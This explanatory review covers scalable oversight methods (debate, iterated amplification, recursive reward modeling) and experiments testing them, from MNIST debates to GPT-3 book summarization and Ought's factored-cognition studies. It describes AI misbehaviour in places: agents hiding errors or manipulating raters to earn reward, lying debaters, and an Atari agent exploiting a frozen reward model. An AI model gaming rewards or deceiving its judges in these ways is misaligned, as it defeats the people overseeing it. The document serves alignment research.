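# Testing debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling with language models

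## The three proposals as first stated in 2018

Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling are three methods proposed in 2018 for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other while a person decides who wins. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with help from several copies of the model in training, the model learns to match those answers, and the cycle repeats. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) suggested recursive reward modeling, in which agents already trained on simpler tasks could help people evaluate, and so train, the next agent.

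Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling are methods of scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise AI systems accurately on tasks too hard for people to check alone. All three were first proposed for abstract agents and reinforcement learners rather than language models, and were tested on handwritten digits and small puzzles, or not at all. Researchers, including some who had made the original proposals, later adapted them for language models, beginning with the summarization of whole books in 2021. What those experiments can show about the original proposals depends on which parts the researchers kept.

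### The shared problem

A machine-learning system improves by following a signal of how well it has done. In Go, a program can compute the signal from the score. For recognizing photographs, people supply it by labeling examples. People can also judge some tasks they can't perform, such as whether a simulated robot has done a backflip. Other tasks are too complex for people to perform or judge. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives two examples: designing a complicated transit system and managing every detail of the security of a large computer network. A city could build the transit system and see how well it works, but Christiano and colleagues point out that each new data point would then arrive after a ten-year delay.

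The usual workaround is a proxy, something measurable that tends to go along with what people want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. An agent that maximizes satisfaction ratings hard enough may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate the users who give the ratings.

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text. Fine-tuning means training the network further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. In supervised learning, the examples include the correct output. In reinforcement learning, the system produces its own output, receives a number called the reward, and learns to produce outputs that receive higher rewards. People are too slow to score millions of outputs, so developers collect human judgments on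 a sample, often just which of two outputs is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Its predictions then serve as the rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It cannot correct for what its evaluators miss. If they regularly prefer answers with a well-hidden error, the reward model learns the same preference and the system learns to hide errors. Reward hacking means gaining reward from an evaluator's mistakes instead of by doing the task well.

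### Debate

The debate game has five steps.

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states its answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks the winner.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each agent to raise its own chance of winning.

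Both agents can be copies of one network that learns by self-play, as the program AlphaGo Zero did with Go. The argument is needed only during training, so once the agent has learned, a user can stop after the second step and take the answer.

The method rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds, an agent that opens with a lie can expect its opponent to expose the lie, so the policy that wins most often is to tell the truth and have the supporting details ready. Because the agents pick their own answers, training never requires any of them to defend a falsehood or fool the judge, which Irving and colleagues count among their reasons for optimism.

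The running example for debate is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A complete treatment of the question would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it. The outcome of that path is still evidence about the whole tree, because each agent chose its moves to attack the other's weakest points. Similarly, an amateur watching two professional Go players cannot follow the moves but can count the score at the end by knowing the rules. Such short debates are somewhat rigid. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, even if Hawaii were the best choice of all.

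Irving and colleagues make the idea precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they take. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. On its own, H can settle only the problems in the class P, those solvable in polynomial time. If an agent may first show H a supporting statement x, H can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check. If an opponent may then reply with y, the answer is yes only if there is an x such that, for all y, H still says yes. Each further statement adds another "there is" (∃) or "for all" (∀) and takes H one level up the hierarchy of problem classes that begins with P and NP.

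| Statements before the verdict | Condition for the answer "yes" | Problems within reach | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

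PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, over polynomially many steps, gives the right answer.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can settle a large question. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice says 78,499. The judge has no time to test a million numbers, so the rules require Alice to give a count for each half of the range. The correct counts are 41,538 below 500,000 and 36,960 from there up. The judge checks that Alice's two counts add up to 78,499, so at least one of them has to be false. Say she gives 36,961 for the upper half. Bob points to that half, and Alice must split it again. Each split halves the disputed range, so after about 20 splits (2²⁰ is 1,048,576) one number remains, and Alice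 has made a false claim about it, perhaps that 999,999 is prime. The judge tests that number, finds that it is divisible by 3, and awards the game to Bob. The judge has done only about 20 additions and one primality test. If Alice had given the correct count at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

Bob can play this way only because he knows the correct count for every range that comes up. Later debates between people ran into trouble at exactly this point, with obfuscated arguments: false arguments of many steps whose flaw neither debater can locate. The theorem cannot show the problem, because it gives the debaters unlimited computing power and the judge freedom from error, and Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy only. (The reach in theory can go higher still. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, cites a proof that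 debaters who may also cross-examine each other can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in NEXP, a class at least as large as PSPACE. He adds that the difference may mean little for debaters of limited strength.)

Irving and colleagues raise several worries about debate themselves. Human judges, unlike H, may hold on to what they already believe, whatever Bob says. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence together, while a debate follows one line of argument. Training might also fail to stabilize. Both agents could become honest and forget how to catch lies because they no longer meet any, and then one could go back to lying and win for a while. Hubinger adds a worry about the central claim, which is that some positions may be harder to defend than others, whether or not they are true, because the argument for them has more parts.

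### Iterated amplification

In amplification, a person H and several copies of X, the model in training, work as a team, with no opponent. Christiano and colleagues write this team as Amplifyᴴ(X). Given a question Q, H thinks of a useful subquestion Q₁, passes it to X and reads the answer A₁. H does this k times and then writes an answer A to Q. X learns from the pairs (Q, A) by supervised learning until it can directly give the kind of answer that H needed k subquestions to reach. Researchers call this step distillation. The improved X then rejoins H, the team's answers improve, X trains on those better answers, and the cycle repeats.

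One of the paper's toy tasks shows this growth clearly. The task is to find where item x ends up after k applications of a fixed reshuffling σ of 64 items. To find its place after 40 reshuffles, H asks X where x lands after 20, and then where the item in that position lands after another 20. At first X answers at random, but H can work out two or three reshuffles alone by looking up single ones, and X learns to copy those answers. With X's help, H can then get four to seven reshuffles right, and X learns these too. Three more rounds, each roughly doubling the range, extend it to 63 reshuffles.

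To save human time, Christiano and colleagues train another model, H′, to predict H's decisions about which subquestion to ask next and how to turn the subanswers into an answer. H′ then takes H's place in the team and generates the pairs from which X learns. They expect H′ to need much less data than X would, since it only has to learn how to break down questions and combine subanswers. H still has to provide decisions throughout training, because the subanswers change as X improves and H′ needs examples of how H responds to the new ones.

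All of this assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy alone. The margin can be small, because X can still learn from ten copies that together are only "10% better" than one. According to OpenAI's announcement, the person must be able to break a piece of the task into clearly smaller pieces and to do the smallest pieces. For example, they might split "defend the servers and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the interaction of the two, and one of the smallest pieces might be judging whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

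If everything goes well, X approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of H would answer. It need not follow the same steps, because the subquestions are used only to produce training data. Hubinger thinks there may be problems X cannot solve, because they require a flash of insight that no tree of people splitting up questions can reproduce.

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. In theory, the two can solve the same class of problems, PSPACE, which can be defined using either games of polynomial length, as in debate, or recursion of polynomial depth, as in amplification. In practice, the depth they need can differ a lot. Suppose the trained system must pick the best of 1,000 vacation spots. If the judge can compare any two places, a debate needs only two statements, because Alice names the best place and Bob cannot name a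 better one. Amplification by pairwise comparison needs about ten levels, because H can only halve the number of candidates at each level.

### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues start from ordinary reward modeling, in which a network learns from a user's feedback what the user wants, and an agent then learns to deliver it through reinforcement learning. They assume that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They admit an exception to the second assumption, which is that a yes-or-no answer may be no easier to check than to give unless the user also asks for an explanation. This exception matters for later work, much of which uses questions with two possible answers.

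Recursion is used when outcomes are too complicated for the user to evaluate alone. The user first trains an agent A₁ on a task simple enough to judge without help. After that, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate the work of agent Aₖ. It might summarize long material, look up relevant facts or solve a part of the problem that the user has separated out. The user's feedback then trains a reward model, which is used to train Aₖ.

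Suppose the user wants an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and grading every draft would be slow and very expensive, so helper agents extract the plot, check spelling and grammar, summarize character development and assess the flow of the prose. The user then grades the novel using their reports. Each job covers one aspect of the novel and takes far less writing than the novel does. Most educated people could do these jobs, and reward modeling can train the helpers too.

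The user has to think of everything that matters, because if no helper checks, say, whether the ending follows from what came before, the author agent can sacrifice the ending for anything that does earn reward. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the mistakes of agent Aₖ₋₁ cause larger mistakes in agent Aₖ, and so on up the series. They say that if the errors stay bounded and each round of reward modeling produces an aligned agent, one could argue that the whole series is aligned, using an argument analogous to mathematical induction.

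Leike and colleagues reuse the formula with two quantifiers, which they credit to Irving and colleagues. Agent A₂ proposes a behavior x, agent A₁ responds with assistance y, and the user judges whether there is an x such that for all y the result is good. In debate, y comes from an opponent trying to make x fail, as "for all y" requires. In recursive reward modeling, y is help, so the formula suits a helper that looks for faults better than one that summarizes a plot.

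Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification. A commenter on the announcement, *New safety research agenda*, asked what was new in it, since Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively. Hubinger explains that a person still works with the current model, but the next model maximizes a reward learned from that team's feedback instead of imitating the team. The next model can therefore find solutions that no person would have thought of, but this also makes the end result harder to trust. In the limit, imitation yields a tree of people consulting people, while reward modeling yields a tree that also contains powerful optimizers. Hubinger calls it a "very open question" whether such a tree would be safe.

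### Toy tests in place of language

Natural language was the eventual goal for debate from the beginning. Irving and colleagues put off using it because open-ended dialogue programs were still far below human performance and their quality was hard to measure, so they looked for games without language in the meantime. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes the language modeling of the day as "insufficient for this task", and MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?* also reported that AI programs would need better technology than existed to argue with one another.

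Debate is meant for agents that are better than people at the task, and in 2018 there were few such agents. As a substitute for greater ability, Irving and colleagues gave the debaters information that the judge could not see and limited how much of it they could reveal. Besides images, Irving and colleagues suggested using a Wikipedia page that only the debaters can read, with only one word allowed to be revealed. Many later experiments with language models use some version of this information gap. It is an imperfect substitute for a gap in ability, because a judge who lacks a fact needs only to see it, but one who cannot follow a line of reasoning may see every step and still get it wrong.

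The debate experiment used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained on labeled images to guess a digit from a few bright pixels picked at random. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing one bright pixel each. The experimenters assigned one player to argue for the true digit and the other to argue for a false one. They reasoned that if an honest player could beat every possible liar, then agents free to choose would choose honesty. In one version the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, and in the other the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

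| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may change the lie | Debate, liar commits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The last column holds the figures that people usually quote. They come from a fair test of honesty, because the experimenters played nine games per image, one for each possible lie, and counted the image as lost if any lie succeeded. But commitment accounts for a large part of the gain. With six pixels, letting the two players choose what the judge sees adds 15 points, and forcing the liar to commit adds another 14.5. With four pixels, commitment adds 25.5 of the 37 points gained. Irving and colleagues also conclude that a debate can be short only if each side declares its argument beforehand. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passes easily for an 8, probably because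 the honest player could reveal only bright pixels and so could not show a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

A tree search chose the debaters' moves, running 10,000 simulated continuations per move and using the actual judge to evaluate each one. This approximates perfect play, but because the debaters were not trained, it leaves open whether a learning agent would reach that level. The judge was not a person, though some people at OpenAI did play informal games over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* later argued that experiments with people should not wait for better machine learning.

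Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic tasks. One was the reshuffling problem above. In the others X had to evaluate a variable defined by a chain of assignments, add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the label attached to a group of connected points. In place of the human H they wrote a short program for each task that knew how to split up its questions. X never saw a correct answer to a question it was learning. (H could look up elementary facts, such as the result of a single reshuffle, and these were always right, much as a pixel in the MNIST game could not lie.)

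X nonetheless learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. Direct training took tens of millions of labeled examples, while amplification consulted the splitting program between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to require much more, since merely predicting what H will ask might take a good language model. They also say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world questions.

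In the 2018 amplification experiments, X was already a Transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, but its "sentences" were strings of two to eight symbols from a vocabulary of 10 to 30. The experiments did not yet involve natural language or people.

Leike and colleagues ran no experiment on recursive reward modeling. The only data they plot come from earlier work by Ibarz and others on Atari games, with one reward model, one agent and no helpers. Those plots show problems even in a single round of reward modeling. In one, an agent trains against a reward model that no longer receives corrections, and the reward from the model keeps rising while the actual game score collapses. In another, the learned reward tracks the true score well in some games, such as Beamrider and Q\*bert, and badly in others, such as Breakout.

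In the Future of Life Institute interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike said that the recursive part was still "only in the idea stage". He said a good test task had to be too hard for people to evaluate directly but easy enough for existing systems to do, and few tasks were both. He considered an artificial task in which agents color the threatened squares on a chessboard to help an amateur who cannot quickly tell whether a position is checkmate. But machines could already play chess, and he thought easier experiments would teach as much about how errors spread. Although later tests used language models, Leike expected people to build agents that act in the world, which he contrasted with the work at OpenAI and the nonprofit Ought on answering questions and fine-tuning language models.

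### Assumptions that later experiments can check

The 2018 papers leave seven assumptions that an experiment with language models can keep, change or drop.

1. The judge is a person. Replacing people with a model makes an experiment cheap, but its result then says little about human biases and human patience.
2. The agents are abler than the judge, which is more than being better informed.
3. Training brings the agents close to optimal play. Debate needs this most, because a lie that a weak opponent fails to catch earns the same reward as the truth.
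4. Training uses no answer key, that is, no list of known correct answers. Experimenters may need one afterwards to score the method, but for the tasks that the proposals are about, no such list exists.
5. Debaters choose their own answers. An experimenter who assigns the sides can find out whether the honest one wins, but not whether an agent left to itself would take it.
6. The recursion repeats. A single round of help cannot show whether errors shrink or grow over many.
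7. The assistance is easier to judge than the task. Someone who cannot evaluate a novel must still be able to tell a faithful plot summary from a misleading one, or the helpers need helpers of their own.

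## Summarizing whole books with GPT-3

Three years later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues ran the first large test of these proposals on a language model. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize entire novels. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who led the 2018 papers on amplification and recursive reward modeling, managed the team. OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), calls the project the "first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques."

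A person can judge a summary of a news article in a few minutes, but has to read a whole novel before judging a summary of it. Labelers, the people OpenAI paid to write and compare summaries, took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it. GPT-3's context window, the amount of text it could take in at once, was also too small for a book, at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 1,500 words. Wu and colleagues got around both problems with task decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller tasks whose answers help to do or evaluate the whole.

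### The tree of summaries

If a text is short enough, the model summarizes it directly. Otherwise, a simple program cuts it into pieces of similar length, at chapter or paragraph breaks where possible. The model summarizes each piece, and the program joins the summaries in their original order. The joined summaries become the next text, and the process repeats until one summary is left. The result is a tree, with short sections of the book as its leaves and the final summary at the top.

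Each step aims to shorten the text by a factor of 5 to 10. With a factor of about 6, a novel of 100,000 words would go through the tree like this:

| Input to the model | Number of inputs | Words in each | Words in each summary | Total words left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of the novel | 200 | 500 | 80 | 16,000 |
| Groups of 10 section summaries | 20 | 800 | 130 | 2,600 |
| Groups of 6 or 7 of the resulting summaries | 3 | about 870 | 145 | 435 |
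| The last 3 summaries together | 1 | 435 | 145 | 145 |

The model runs 224 times and never summarizes more than about 900 words at once. The last step shortens the text less because little is left to combine. Actual books had about the same structure, averaging about 200 summaries at the lowest level and 20 at the next. *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, gives the lengths for *Romeo and Juliet* from OpenAI's online demonstration. The play's 25,433 words became 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then seven totaling 692, then one of 116.

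A section from the middle of a novel is hard to understand by itself, so the model's input also includes earlier summaries from the same level of the tree, as many as fit in its context window. For section 150, the input includes summaries of the sections just before it, but not their text.

One model wrote all the summaries in the tree. Wu and colleagues first tried separate models for the leaves and the level above, but a single model worked better. One model could do all the tasks in the tree because they are nearly the same, each turning a text into a shorter one.

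### Training on parts of books

Labelers first wrote summaries, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them by supervised learning. Labelers then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and the team used their choices for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A penalty limited how far the model drifted from its supervised version. Even so, at one stage the model very often began summaries with somebody's name followed by "reflects", and the team started each round from the latest supervised model.

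Comparisons took labelers much less time than demonstrations. Labelers needed about 6.5 minutes to read a leaf section and write a summary, but less than two minutes per comparison, because they could read the section once and compare three summaries of it. Comparisons were also more useful than demonstrations once the model was reasonably good. On leaf sections, a smaller GPT-3 trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations.

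The team trained the model from the bottom of the tree upward, starting with the opening leaves of each book. It then moved to the "first subtree", the opening 10 to 13 leaves and the one summary that joins them, and finally to the full tree. Starting higher up would have wasted the labelers' time, because they would have been comparing summaries of lower-level summaries that were still gibberish.

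At the higher levels of the tree, labelers read summaries written by the model. Near the top, a labeler read several hundred words of these and then either summarized them or compared a few candidate summaries, which took 10 to 15 minutes. Reading a whole book and summarizing it took more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long. Wu and colleagues estimate that the labor behind 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 whole books. The two counts are not equivalent, since each demonstration or comparison covers only one step in a tree, but doubling the length of a book does not make any step longer.

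### Ratings by people who had read the books

For the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, all too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Older books would have been a poor test because GPT-3 had learned about them in training. When the team renamed the characters in a Harry Potter book, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort".

Two labelers read each book, summarized it, and then rated each other's summaries and the models' from 1 to 7. The best model, a GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, earned a 6 for over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for over 15%. OpenAI puts the average human summary at about 6. The model averaged far below that, but well above the same network trained only on demonstrations.

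The summaries usually contained important events but often read like a list of them. Labelers complained most about mixed-up characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency. The model summarized nonfiction better than fiction. All six nonfiction books were among the 11 with the highest-rated model summaries, and the only book that labelers considered plotless ranked second. This may be because nonfiction chapters depend less on one another, although six books are too few to tell.

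The most surprising result is that models trained only on the first subtree did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree. The last full-tree model was also noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggest several causes, including too little tuning and noisy comparisons at the higher levels, but they find none of them convincing for that last drop and cannot rule out a bug or bad luck.

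Feedback on a small part of the tree was enough, which saves labor but makes the result a weaker test of recursive oversight. Feedback from the higher levels, where labelers depended on the model's help, brought no measurable improvement. The model could apparently apply what it had learned at the lower levels because the tasks were so similar. This might not work for a task whose upper levels need different skills.

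### How errors move up the tree

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model was given only a short section and summarized this as a marriage proposal. The model writing the next level of summary is given only the statement that someone proposed, not the passage itself.

Something similar happened in OpenAI's demonstration with *Romeo and Juliet*, where a misreading carried through to the final 116-word summary. According to the summary, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave. In the play, he buys it for himself and remarks on the way there that he will use it at her grave.

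A point from a typical novel has to survive four summaries. If each one gets it right nine times in ten, the point reaches the final summary intact only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Consistent with this, whole-book summaries were rated lower than the summaries at any single step. Omissions also add up. A leaf summary may drop a clue in a mystery because it looks trivial until the last chapter. Love or resentment that builds through dozens of small signs may be missing from the final summary because each sign was too minor to include in a chapter summary.

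Training also changed the model's inputs. The model learned to combine summaries written by an earlier version of itself, but when run on a whole book, it had to combine summaries from its current version, which looked different. Each new round of training changed them again. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift and expect it to be worst late in a book and high in the tree. They didn't measure it systematically, but they noticed that more training on leaf sections generally improved the summaries one level up. They also found that labelers agreed less with one another when the input summaries were incoherent, so the feedback was least reliable where the most errors had accumulated.

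The rules for labelers did not prevent this. Labelers judged a summary only against its direct input, which above the leaves meant other summaries. If a leaf summary contains the mistaken marriage proposal, a summary one level up counts as accurate if it repeats the proposal and wrong if it changes it back into a dance. Reward also did not pass between levels, so the model was not rewarded at a leaf for keeping a clue needed for the ending.

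Wu and colleagues would have preferred labelers to judge each summary against the whole part of the book it covers, using the lower-level summaries as help and checking the original text when something seemed wrong. They decided against this because GPT-3's context window was too small, and because it would have complicated the software and made the labelers' job harder.

### Whether it was amplification or recursive reward modeling

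Wu and colleagues describe their method as a specific case of iterated amplification, except that the decomposition is fixed and training starts at the leaves instead of using the entire tree. A third, more important difference is that the team skipped distillation. In the 2018 reshuffling task, distillation extended the model's range each round, but GPT-3 could still read only 2,048 tokens at a time after training, and every new book had to go through the whole tree.

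Wu and colleagues left out distillation, which would have meant training one model to go straight from a book to its summary. This would have required a model with a very large context window. They also did not expect it to save much computation when the model is in use, since most of the computation happens at the leaves.

A program did all the splitting, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a person or a model could have found better subtasks. A reader who meets a new character in chapter 9 might want to ask who this is, and a model that had read chapter 2 could answer, but the tree doesn't allow such questions. A small trial suggests that questions could help. The team inserted a question about the book into the prompt at every step, so that each summary could keep whatever was relevant to it. The final summaries contained correct answers to 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10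 for ordinary summaries.

There is a better case for calling the project recursive reward modeling. Wu and colleagues say their method qualifies if the purpose of the lower summaries is to help a person evaluate the higher ones, and OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* later lists the project as an example. The lower summaries did save evaluators time. But in Leike and colleagues' example of the fantasy novel, the helpers report on the novel to a user who grades the novel itself. Labelers in the book project graded whether a higher summary agreed with the lower ones, which played the role of the helpers' reports. Their task gave them no way to discover errors in those lower summaries, so the reward at the top measured how well the model had summarized its own earlier output. The people who had read the books could tell whether the final summary was true, but they only scored the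 finished models.

Other assumptions from 2018 held up better. The judges were people, and training used no known correct summaries of whole books. The recursion had three levels above the leaves, more than a single round of help. However, the model summarized worse than its judges did, and the books were hard to evaluate because they were long. A labeler who doubted a summary could have checked it by reading the book, but reading more would not help with a task that people cannot follow at all.

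### Book summaries since 2021

Researchers kept using the tree after GPT-3. *BooookScore* (2023) reproduced it with prompts alone, under the name "hierarchical merging", and compared it with a method in which the model goes through the book once and keeps revising a single summary. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) notes that merging still fails to give faithful summaries, even with the best models. It adds relevant passages from the source during merging, which made the summaries of Llama 3.1 models more faithful. Wu and colleagues had wanted similar access to the original text for their labelers. For books that exceed a model's context window, *BookAsSumQA* (2025) still used both merging and the running summary.

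Few books now exceed the largest context windows. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which can each take in about a million tokens, the full text of each of 25 classics in a single prompt. They also asked for summaries from memory and had the two models judge which summaries were more complete. Summaries from the text usually won. But summaries from memory often won for *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, and with Gemini also for *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*, so a model can evidently make poor use of a book even when the whole text is in its window.

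*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) checked which parts of a book the summaries cover. They collected summaries of 150 novels from Wikipedia and from nine models, and matched each sentence to the chapters it describes. The Wikipedia summaries skipped 22% of chapters. GPT-5.4 skipped 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%, even though these averages include summaries that the models wrote from the title and author alone. Most models gave too much space to endings, and more so when they had the full text, whereas GPT-3's labelers had complained of a bias toward the earlier parts. The strongest models are close to human summarizers in coverage without using a tree, though a summary with good coverage can still be inaccurate.

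Long context windows have therefore removed one of the two reasons for the decomposition. A model can now read the whole book, and window size no longer prevents the distillation that Wu and colleagues skipped. The other reason remains, which is that evaluators want help because people need 12 hours to read a novel.

Splitting can also improve a model's work on texts that fit in its window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores the text outside the window and lets the model write code that splits it and calls a language model on the pieces. One test uses 131,000 tokens, about half of GPT-5's window, and nearly every line affects the answer. GPT-5 scored 44 when it read everything at once and 56 when it could pass pieces to the smaller GPT-5-mini. On a 32,000-token version that requires comparing pairs of entries, the score rose from 0.1 to 58. The model chooses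 its own decomposition, which Wu and colleagues had left as an open question. But the method is meant to produce better answers, and no person judges the intermediate steps.

Models could also take over some of the checking. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether they can tell accurate summaries of long stretches of novels from summaries with errors, where guessing would score 50%. With 100,000 tokens of text, DeepSeek-v4-flash was right 83% of the time, GPT-5.2 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67%. DeepSeek-v4-flash did slightly worse, at 78.5%, with only 16,000 tokens, so length was not the only difficulty. Stronger models have come out since.

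The benchmark's creators also tried cutting each summary into short segments, having a model compare every segment with the matching part of the novel, and passing the summary only if all its segments passed. At 64,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2 from 81% to 83% but lowered the weaker DeepSeek-v3 from 68% to about the level of guessing. They think DeepSeek-v3 made more mistakes on individual segments, and one false alarm is enough to reject an accurate summary.

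## Answering questions by splitting them into smaller ones

In the book project, a program cut up every novel the same way, and all the pieces needed the same kind of work. But in iterated amplification, the person in the team has to find subquestions that fit each question, and the copies of the model have to answer them without seeing the rest. If people can't split some hard questions this way, training a model on the team's answers won't help with those questions.

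The nonprofit Ought mainly studied this assumption. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines the term as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small and mostly independent ones. The early experiments used people and no machine learning. According to Owain Evans, one of the researchers, the purpose was to learn whether amplification, debate and related methods are viable.

### Ten minutes per programmer

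*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require some mathematics and programming. The experiment ran from September to November 2018. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document of notes and a shared code editor, then handed both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

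The players solved four of the 40 problems they started. This result is less poor than it sounds, because they spent an average of 72 minutes per problem (48 hours in total), and someone working alone might have needed as long. Also, 15 of the 40 chains had five players or fewer. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay than alone, and they did not run a rigorous comparison.

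One chain of 41 players spent nearly seven hours in total and didn't reach the right answer because of a bug in a single line of code. To find the bug, a player would have had to understand a large problem and a large program in ten minutes. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. They made the most progress when someone had left a step that required no knowledge of the rest of the work, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

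Relay is a poor model of amplification, though, because the work passes along a line instead of branching into a tree. Each player inherited all the earlier players' work, whereas in amplification, whoever gets the prime-number step sees only that step. In 2019 Ought ran experiments with software called Mosaic, which arranged subtasks in a tree and showed each user only one. Ought did not continue the relay experiments, and Goldhaber later wrote that there wasn't much to conclude from them about factored cognition, since the trouble could have come from the problems, the teams or the software.

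### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) also tried splitting up the evaluation of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then built a case for the claim out of subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the case.

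The judges had not read the review, and each judgment covered one step. For some steps, they saw a subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals. For others, they saw the main claim with its subclaims and judged how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. The main claim passed only if every step did. In Irving and colleagues' original proposal for debate, the judge instead reads the whole exchange before picking a winner.

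Ought analyzed 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw a claim with no argument could only guess. With the two-level arguments, the most accurate rule for combining judgments passed a claim only if practically no judge, at any step, put the likelihood below 23%. Ten true claims and one false claim passed, so 34 of the 49 verdicts (69%) were correct. But Ought chose that rule after seeing the judgments. A more ordinary rule, which required the 25th percentile of the judgments on each step to be above 50%, gave 59%. The judges disagreed so much that accuracy depended heavily on how Ought combined their judgments.

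Ought also tested shorter arguments, in which quotations supported the main claim directly. Verdicts on these were 65% correct under the rule that worked best for them, and Ought could not tell whether accuracy differed between the two lengths. This is a problem for amplification, which depends on deeper trees making it possible to answer more questions.

Splitting the questions caused several of the mistakes. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which suggest teenagers when read alone. The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review, so no short quotation could correct the impression. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in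 China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The judges didn't notice that the subclaims failed to prove the claim, and the opposing expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations.

### From people to language models

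By 2021 Ought was building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. *Ought's theory of change* describes picking out building blocks of research, such as search, summarization and classification, and turning them into tasks for a language model. This continued the earlier work, with the aim of supervising a system's reasoning step by step instead of rewarding its final results (Ought, 2022). Such supervision requires splitting a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate them and give feedback.

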